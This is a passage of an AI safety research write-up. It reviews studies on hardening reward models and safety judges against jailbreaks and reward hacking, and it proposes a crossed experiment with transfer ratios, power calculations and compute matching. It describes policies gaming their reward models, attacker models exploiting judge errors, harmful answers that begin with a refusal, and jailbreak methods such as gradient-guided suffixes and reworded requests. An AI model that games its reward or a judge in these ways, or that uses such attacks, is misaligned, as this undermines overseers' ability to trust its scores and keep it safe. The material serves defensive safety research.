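where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It has its minimum, 0.69, at Δ = 0 and rises to 1.13 when one response leads by 2 points. This teaches the reward model to ignore length, tone and formatting without anyone having to list them. A filter then keeps mainly the comparisons that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, so the method has something in common with adversarial training, though nobody trains an attacker.

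The researchers then sampled up to 32 responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for each prompt in WildGuardTest, a safety test set, and had a reward model pick the best. A safety classifier labeled the chosen responses. The table gives attack success rates in percent for an ordinary reward model, one trained with RRM (the method that adds responses from other prompts), and Crome.

| Samples per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
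|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Crome's advantage grows from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points, at a similar refusal rate on harmless prompts (6.0% against 5.8% with 32 samples). Srivastava and colleagues present this as better detection of jailbreaks.

All three reward models made the system easier to jailbreak as it chose from more samples, and this rise down each column is larger than the differences between columns. Refusals of harmless prompts also became rarer, falling from 7.4% to 5.8% with the ordinary reward model, so all three seem to favor answering over refusing. The rise is slower with Crome, which allows about as many successful attacks with 32 samples as the ordinary reward model does with 16.

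This is weak evidence that general hardening affects jailbreaks. It also shows how little of a benchmark gain may reach the user. On RewardBench, Crome's accuracy on safety comparisons was almost 10 points higher than the ordinary reward model's (87.1% against 77.5%), while attack success fell by less than 3 points. The paper reports no error margins for the attack success rates. The experiments also used Crome to choose among 32 samples instead of training a policy on it, which is mild optimization (a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats by the usual formula).

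No one appears to have published a jailbreak test of policies trained on reward models that were hardened with a trained attacker. Bukharin and colleagues judged the policies trained on their Adv-RM reward models by gold reward and by how long training stayed stable. Adv-RM left accuracy on safety comparisons almost unchanged, so a large effect on jailbreaks would be surprising.

### Changing the safety score and the training objective separately

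*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) separates the effect of the scoring model from the rest of training more cleanly than *ARES* does. It builds on Safe RLHF, where a cost model scores harmfulness, and changes both the cost model and the objective used to train the policy. Pairing the old and new cost models with the old and new objectives gives four policies. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that human raters considered safe.

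| | Old training objective | New training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Old cost model | 57.0 | 67.5 |
| New cost model | 71.0 | 91.5 |

The new cost model added 14 points under the old objective and 24 under the new one. A separate safety classifier showed the same pattern, with gains of 15 and 30 points. A better safety score therefore helped under both objectives, and it helped more under the new one, which made better use of it.

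On JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, the all-old policy failed on 86 of 200 prompts and the all-new one on 17. Both parts changed at once, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the cost model. The two cost models also differ in design, so the experiment supports the general idea that a better scoring model makes a safer policy but doesn't test adversarial training.

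### Self-play against a fixed judge

Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacker and a defender against each other, using a learned judge to decide who wins. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the same model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender. A safety classifier labels the request and the response, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Half the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of those, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

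The paper proves that at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender's answers are safe for every prompt, meaning that the reward model gives them a score of at least zero. A plain refusal scores zero, so a defender that scored below zero on some prompt could do better by refusing it. The theorem doesn't rule out harmful answers that the reward model mistakenly scores at zero or above.

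Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced attack success on the adversarial part of HarmBench from 13.1% to 8.3% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Self-play reduced it to 4.6%. Both setups used the same judge, so the further reduction from self-play came from better attacks rather than a better reward.

In one comparison, the researchers did change the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the WildGuard classifier as the judge, then repeated the training with the newer and more capable Qwen3Guard. Attack success on adversarial HarmBench prompts was 27.8% before training, 16.1% with WildGuard and 14.2% with Qwen3Guard. With the newer judge, eight of 11 safety measures improved and one was unchanged. The two that got worse both measure willingness to answer harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard may be stricter as well as more accurate. Even if greater accuracy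 explains all of the improvement, the gain is small compared with the effect of self-play.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had merely learned to exploit its judge's errors. The model trained with Qwen3Guard still did well when WildGuard scored it, and other judges confirmed lower success rates for attacks that adapt to the target's replies. That makes overfitting to one judge unlikely. These checks would miss errors that all the judges share, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found to be common. One multi-turn adaptive attack still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88%.

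The attacker can also exploit the judge's errors. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* gives an example in which the original request was for a social security number. The attacker's rewritten prompt contained only rules for formatting the response, but the judge still rewarded it. A defender trained on such prompts learns nothing useful about jailbreaks.

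Most related systems also keep the judge fixed. *MAGIC* (2026) and *DACE* (2026) both use Qwen3Guard, with separate rewards to discourage needless refusals. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a prompted judge score each response from 1 to 5. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) mainly has its judge pick the better of two responses, and tries numerical scores as a variant. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) instead trains its evaluator in the same loop as the attacker and defender. If that loop produces a safer policy, the cause could be either the attacker or the evaluator, so a run with the evaluator frozen would be the useful comparison.

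*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker model trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The researchers used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in a later exercise the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. However, the exercise tested prompt injection, and for some of the training tasks ordinary code can check whether an injection worked, so those tasks have no learned reward model to harden.

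For jailbreaks, the attacker's reward is a rubric score for how close a response comes to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues had to add two filters to stop the attacker from gaming this score. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, and the other rejects prompts that don't resemble a real conversation. Both filters repair the reward, but the published robustness results don't show how much either contributed to the defender's robustness.

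### Preference optimization as a rival explanation

Preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons or on a reward model, might by itself make the policy harder to jailbreak, even if no one hardened the reward. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) give the best-known evidence in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They used gradient-guided search to find 20-token suffixes for 25 harmful requests and tested them on 13 open models. Six of the models had gone through preference optimization for safety, while the others had learned mainly by imitating example responses.

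Suffixes found on the imitation-trained models had almost no effect on the six preference-optimized models. Searching for suffixes directly on the target model showed a similar difference. After 100 search steps, suffixes had raised the rate of harmful responses by at least 40 percentage points on the imitation-trained models examined, but had not raised it at all on two of the preference-optimized models. Even with up to 24 hours of search per suffix, the average increase on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was only 4 points.

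Learning to refuse doesn't explain the difference. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on responses written by the Llama 2 chat model. The resulting model was nearly as safe as preference-optimized models on plain harmful requests, but adversarial suffixes easily jailbroke it.

In the study's only controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and one by direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The two were equally easy to attack, which counts against the study's main contrast. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimization to work well. That may be right, but the main contrast then depends on models that also differ in data and scale, and several of the robust ones had gone through extensive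 human red-teaming. The researchers also used a safety classifier to label responses as harmful, without human checks.

Additional reinforcement learning of any kind could also explain part of the improvement in *ARES*, where the policy's HarmBench safety rose from 0.66 to 0.95. Reinforcement learning on general helpfulness data, with no safety examples, raised it to 0.75. That gain is as large as the difference between repairing the policy alone and repairing both the policy and the reward model.

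The comparison between the two repairs is better controlled, since both policies went through reinforcement learning and only one had a repaired reward model. It still can't show whether repairing the reward model adds to the robustness Meade and colleagues observed, because they observed robustness to token suffixes and neither policy was attacked with those.

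## Experiments that would settle the question

No published study appears to have tested the same hardened weights against both user jailbreaks and policy optimization. Tamber and colleagues come closest. They attacked hardened reward models with edited text and used some of them to train policies, but they did not test user jailbreaks. Beigi and colleagues tested transfer only between kinds of reward hacking. The missing experiment would mostly combine procedures researchers have already used separately.

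### Five versions of one model

The model has to work as an assistant, so that users can attack it, and as a scorer, so that a policy can train against it. A prompted judge can do both without a new output layer. Wang asks a judge whether a solution is correct, takes the logit (the raw output score) for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", calls the difference G, and uses

R = σ( aG + b )

as the reward, with a and b fitted to samples from the starting policies. The crossed experiment would need to refit a and b for each hardened version. Otherwise a version with compressed scores would give the policy a weaker reward, which acts like a stronger KL penalty.

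All five versions start from the same chat model. The example counts below are illustrative.

| Version | User attacks | Policy-generated attacks | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary data | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| User-hardened | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Policy-hardened | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The ordinary examples are requests and graded responses that contain no attacks. The last four versions get the same amount of training, so any difference between them comes from the kind of data. The version trained on both kinds of attack has as many policy-generated examples as the policy-hardened version, so comparing those two shows what user attacks add.

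Every attack should fool the unhardened model, and both sets of attacks should cover many kinds and take similar compute to find. Training can use the user attacks in two formats. In the assistant format, the model learns to refuse the request. In the judge format, it learns to answer "No" when asked whether a harmful answer to the request is good. If only the judge format protects the scorer, the attack data help harden the scorer but the hardened assistant's weights don't.

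### The tests

The experiment first tests each version against user attacks that adapt to it, including reworded requests, gradient-guided suffixes and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. It then uses each version as the scorer in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. These values cover most of the range in the studies so far.

The experiments should use a gold reward throughout, but only to measure true quality, not to train an attacker, filter attacks, stop a run early or choose settings. Math problems with answer keys provide the most reliable gold reward. For open-ended requests, a large reward model from another family can serve.

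The problems should be hard for the policy, because the experiment can't show whether a defense works if exploits don't take hold without it. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

Some runs should also train on the gold reward. In Wang's experiments, accuracy stayed roughly flat or fell with every judge as the reward. With the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), but the smaller one gained only 2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9). So the judges may have had little to do with the smaller policy's failure to improve.

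In the second stage, the researchers would try to jailbreak the policies that these runs produce. Half the runs should include harmful requests among the training prompts, to show whether a hardened scorer helps only when it grades refusals. The policies compared should be equally helpful and equally far from their starting point.

This stage needs several kinds of attack, because one kind can give the wrong answer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning for safety. After ten queries, an attacker model that rewords requests had a success rate of 98% against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. The success rate of fixed jailbreak templates fell only from 86% to 83%, while that of gradient-guided suffixes rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues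 suggest that the safety training used natural-language attacks and left the model exposed to token sequences outside that distribution.

### The transfer ratio

Count a run as collapsed if the gold reward ends below its starting level while the scorer's reward has risen. The transfer ratio is then

T = ( c₀ − c_off ) / ( c₀ − c_on )

where c₀ is the collapse rate without hardening, c_on the rate after training on the attack being tested, and c_off the rate after training on the other attack. If 50% of runs collapse with the unhardened scorer, 5% with the policy-hardened one and 30% with the user-hardened one, then

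T = ( 50 − 30 ) / ( 50 − 5 ) = 0.44

Training on user attacks has given 44% of the benefit of training on policy-generated attacks. A figure of 100% would mean that both work equally well, and a negative figure would mean that training on user attacks does harm.

Part of this benefit may come from extra training of any kind. Suppose the version trained on ordinary data collapses in 40% of runs. Using 40% as the baseline gives (40 − 30)/(40 − 5), or 0.29, which is the better figure for judging transfer. Comparing the ordinary-data version with the unhardened version shows how much the extra training does by itself.

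The experiment gives a separate ratio for user attacks, using success rates instead of collapse rates and treating the policy-hardened version as off-target. The two ratios may differ. Neither is informative if the on-target training barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Measuring more than collapse

A collapse rate doesn't distinguish a run that barely fails from one that fails completely. The overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 keep more of the information about each run. In these curves, the gold reward is d(α − β′d) for best-of-n and d(α − β′ log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

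Here α is how fast the gold reward rises at first (roughly, for reinforcement learning), and β′ is how strongly exploitation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β′). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β′ − 1), with a height of β′d.

For each version, researchers would fit α and β′ to the gold reward at many distances. The table gives a best-of-n example with invented values and α = 1 throughout.

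| Scorer | β′ | n at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at n = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 0.4 | 12 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Off-target | 0.3 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| On-target | 0.2 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The transfer ratio at n = 1,400 is 0.63/1.25, or 0.5, but it is only 0.33 when calculated from the heights of the peaks. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. The gold reward at a fixed distance is the better choice because the ratio is the same at every distance when all versions have the same α. Gao and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, one α fitted reward models of every size and only β′ changed, but hardening might change both α and β′.

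"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" derives the form of its best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirms it up to n = 60,000, which is a demanding test. The curve for reinforcement learning is less secure, because its slope is infinite at distance d = 0 and the paper treats it as unreliable there. Distances also aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

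These curves describe a gradual decline, and a policy that discovers a trick may collapse suddenly. For that case Wang measures the fooled fraction,

h = ( FPR − FPR₀ ) / ( 1 − FPR₀ )

where FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. If acceptance of wrong answers rises from 27% to 60%, h is 0.45. Wang records when h passes a threshold and where it levels off.

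The result can depend on the threshold. With the strongest judge, h leveled off at about 0.4, so whether a run ever passed 0.5 was partly luck. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy seemed to fool this judge sooner than the smaller one, but at 0.3 there was no clear difference.

### How many runs

To distinguish collapse rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about

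n = [ 1.96 √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84 √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ]² / ( p₁ − p₂ )²

runs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 30% against 10%, this gives 62. Distinguishing 50% from 5% takes only about 15, but 50% from 30%, the off-target gain in the example above, takes 93. Published comparisons have used ten runs per condition or fewer in most cases, so they could easily miss partial transfer.

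The transfer ratio is harder to estimate precisely than any single rate. With 62 runs per rate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.44 is about 0.14 to 0.75, and halving its width would take four times as many runs.

The experiment needs 1,240 runs: 62 for each combination of five versions and four KL penalties. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues took an average of 4.8 GPU-hours each, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and mostly small judges. At that rate, the experiment would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, 25 times what their whole study used. Using a single KL penalty would reduce the total to about 1,500 GPU-hours.

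A continuous measure requires far fewer runs. In Wang's four runs with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, h reached 0.5 at steps 21, 23, 27 and 34. The natural logarithms of these times have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Runs against stronger judges vary more. If their standard deviation is 0.5, detecting a doubling of the time to failure takes about 9 runs per version, or 180 in total. Standard survival methods can handle runs that never fail.

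Runs only count separately if they are independent. Training 62 policies against one hardened scorer tests that scorer much more than it tests the hardening method. With eight hardened copies of the scorer and eight policies per copy, a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same copy makes 64 runs equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Hardening usually takes little compute compared with policy training, so it is better to harden a new copy for every run.

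For fixed attacks, prompts can serve as the unit instead. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each change to a prompt or response lowers a reward model's confidence in the better response. To get a p-value, it randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. It reports a weakness only if the effect is statistically significant and larger than a set margin, and it corrects for testing ten kinds of change. The same procedure could compare two hardened versions on identical attacked prompts.

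### Matching the attackers' compute

A defense can look stronger against one kind of attack only because that attack used less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks by counting the floating-point operations each one uses. A forward pass of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and the backward pass that computes gradients takes about twice as many.

Suppose a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trains against an 8-billion-parameter scorer, and each prompt and its response total 500 tokens. Each response takes 15.5 trillion operations: 1.5 trillion to generate, 1.5 trillion for the comparison with the starting policy, 4.5 trillion for the update and 8 trillion to score. A run with 76,800 responses, the number in Lyu and colleagues' runs, takes about 1.2 million trillion operations.

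The table shows what other attackers can do with the same total, spread over 100 test prompts. The user attacks target the same 8-billion-parameter model, and a judge of the same size checks every attempt. The text lengths are typical of those Ehghaghi and colleagues report.

| Attack | Trillion operations per step | Steps per test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sample | 9.5 | 1,250 |
| Jailbreak template | 36 | 330 |
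| Gradient-guided suffix search | 246 | 48 |

With equal compute, the suffix search therefore gets only about 50 of its usual 500 steps. A comparison at equal numbers of queries would not have shown this.

Comparing whole curves is also better than comparing results at one compute budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded as a function of compute spent, and read off the compute needed to succeed on half of them. Under attacks that reword requests, the curves for their two Qwen3 models cross, because the safety-trained version was easier to break at small budgets and harder at large ones.

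They used at most ten queries, so a longer search might break half the requests even where they report that an attack never did. The compute needed to break half the requests rises with model size partly because each step takes more compute, but that doesn't matter here because all five versions are the same size.

The compute spent finding training attacks needs matching too. Otherwise one hardened version might do better only because someone searched harder for its examples.

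### What each view predicts

The arguments about how user attacks resemble policy optimization lead to different predictions. The table uses the ordinary-data version as the baseline. The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 are judgment calls, so researchers should fix them in advance.

| View | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks exploit the same flaws | Both transfer ratios are at least 0.5 | Both confidence intervals lie below 0.2 |
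| The two attack surfaces are separate | Both ratios are near 0 | Either interval lies above 0.2 |
| Transfer depends on how likely the policy is to write the attack text | Training on prose jailbreaks protects the scorer more than training on gibberish suffixes | Suffixes protect it equally well or better |
| Fresh labels on policy outputs are enough | The version with both attacks collapses as often as the policy-hardened one | The version with both collapses clearly less often |
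| A hardened scorer produces a policy that is harder to jailbreak | Policies trained on hardened scorers take more compute to break | They take no more, even when training included harmful requests |

Testing the third view requires splitting the user-hardened version into two, one trained on prose attacks and one trained on suffix attacks. To test the fourth, the same number of labels must come from the same policies, as in the design above.

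Varying the KL penalty β would test whether a weak penalty requires nearly worst-case robustness. If it does, the advantage of user-hardened scorers over ordinary ones should grow as β falls. At β = 0, every version may eventually collapse, so time to failure would be more informative than the final collapse rate.

In the worked example, an interval from 0.14 to 0.75 would not rule out either of the first two views. The result would be clear only if transfer were nearly complete or nearly absent, or if the researchers used far more runs or a more precise measure.

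### Other explanations to rule out

A hardened scorer might do better only because it judges ordinary responses more accurately. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this. The five versions should therefore have similar held-out loss, which may require stopping their training at different points.

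An assistant can resist attacks by refusing every request, and a judge can do so by rejecting every answer. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two runs that used the WildGuard safety classifier as the reward and differed only in random seed produced policies that refused 59% and 20% of a difficult set of harmless requests. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only when the assistants wrongly refuse at similar rates, and collapse rates are comparable only when the judges accept similar shares of correct answers.

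The result might also depend on the base model. Among Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction with the same small policy leveled off at 0.37 for one model family and 0.85 for another. The whole experiment needs repeating on at least one other family. The gold reward shouldn't come from the same base model as the scorer, since the two might share errors.

Judge error can bias the user-attack tests and the second stage. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, human annotators checked responses that a commercial safety judge called Jev had confidently passed and another judge had flagged. Only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), and the annotators often disagreed with each other. An audit should cover responses from every version, because hardening can change the style of the answers and therefore the judge's error rate.

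*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) recommends evaluating one type of harm at a time instead of combining concerns such as copyright and toxicity into one score. That would make success easier to define in a transfer experiment, though the result would apply to a narrower set of requests. The paper also describes a check from older robustness research, based on the expectation that attacks should do better with more compute. If a defense seems equally strong at every compute budget, the attack may just be badly tuned.

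Finally, the reward must have the same form for every version. *Jev-as-a-Reward* trained some policies on Jev's probability that a response was harmless, and others on Jev's pass-or-fail verdict. The amount of harm that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs that used the probability, but rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs that used pass or fail. Attack success on HarmBench still fell in those two runs, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

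### Cheaper partial tests

*Jev-as-a-Reward* has already used a released jailbreak classifier, WildGuard, as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in the other. But according to one of the two reference judges, harmful responses that WildGuard confidently missed became more common in both runs. The increase was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful requests. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. The other reference judge labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, and no human checked them.

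Some of this looks like reward hacking of a classifier built to handle jailbreaks, but it can't show whether adversarial training helped. To find out, someone would have to train a second copy of the classifier without the adversarial examples and run the same policy training against both. Even ten runs with each classifier would be the first direct comparison.

Another experiment would repeat the policy training by Tamber and colleagues with one hardening method at a time, since they tested only the combined recipe in policy training. It would compare five reward models, one undefended and the others hardened separately with simple edits, token swaps, embedding perturbation and injected sentences. Five runs per reward model at each of two KL penalties would make 50 runs. If only injection training helped, the benefit would not come from the methods borrowed from jailbreak defense. The resulting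 policies could also be tested against jailbreaks without further training.

They have also released their models, so researchers could run a test that takes even less compute because it needs no policy training. They could give the existing reward models jailbreak prompts and count how often each one scores a harmful answer above a refusal. This would test whether reward-model hardening transfers to user attacks, though only when the model is scoring answers.

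Simple probes can also help decide which scorers are worth a full training run. Tiwari and colleagues removed the question from the input of two process reward models but kept the solution unchanged. The average score fell by 0.20 for a Skywork model but by only 0.07 for the Qwen model, which later gave full reward to a policy that solved nothing. This may be a coincidence, since they tested only two models, but a scorer that barely uses the question seems a poor choice for training.

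Lyu and colleagues offer a more systematic measure, exposure, which is the number of undeserved rewards an exploit earns per training step at the start of training. In their main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. That cutoff, set on four judges, correctly predicted whether an exploit would take hold in eight of nine runs with three other judges. Researchers could calculate the highest exposure for each of the five versions before any policy training. If hardening on user attacks left it unchanged, they should expect the first collapse to come about as early as it would without the hardening. The forecast covers only exploits already listed, and researchers would need to recalibrate the cutoff for other policies and training settings.
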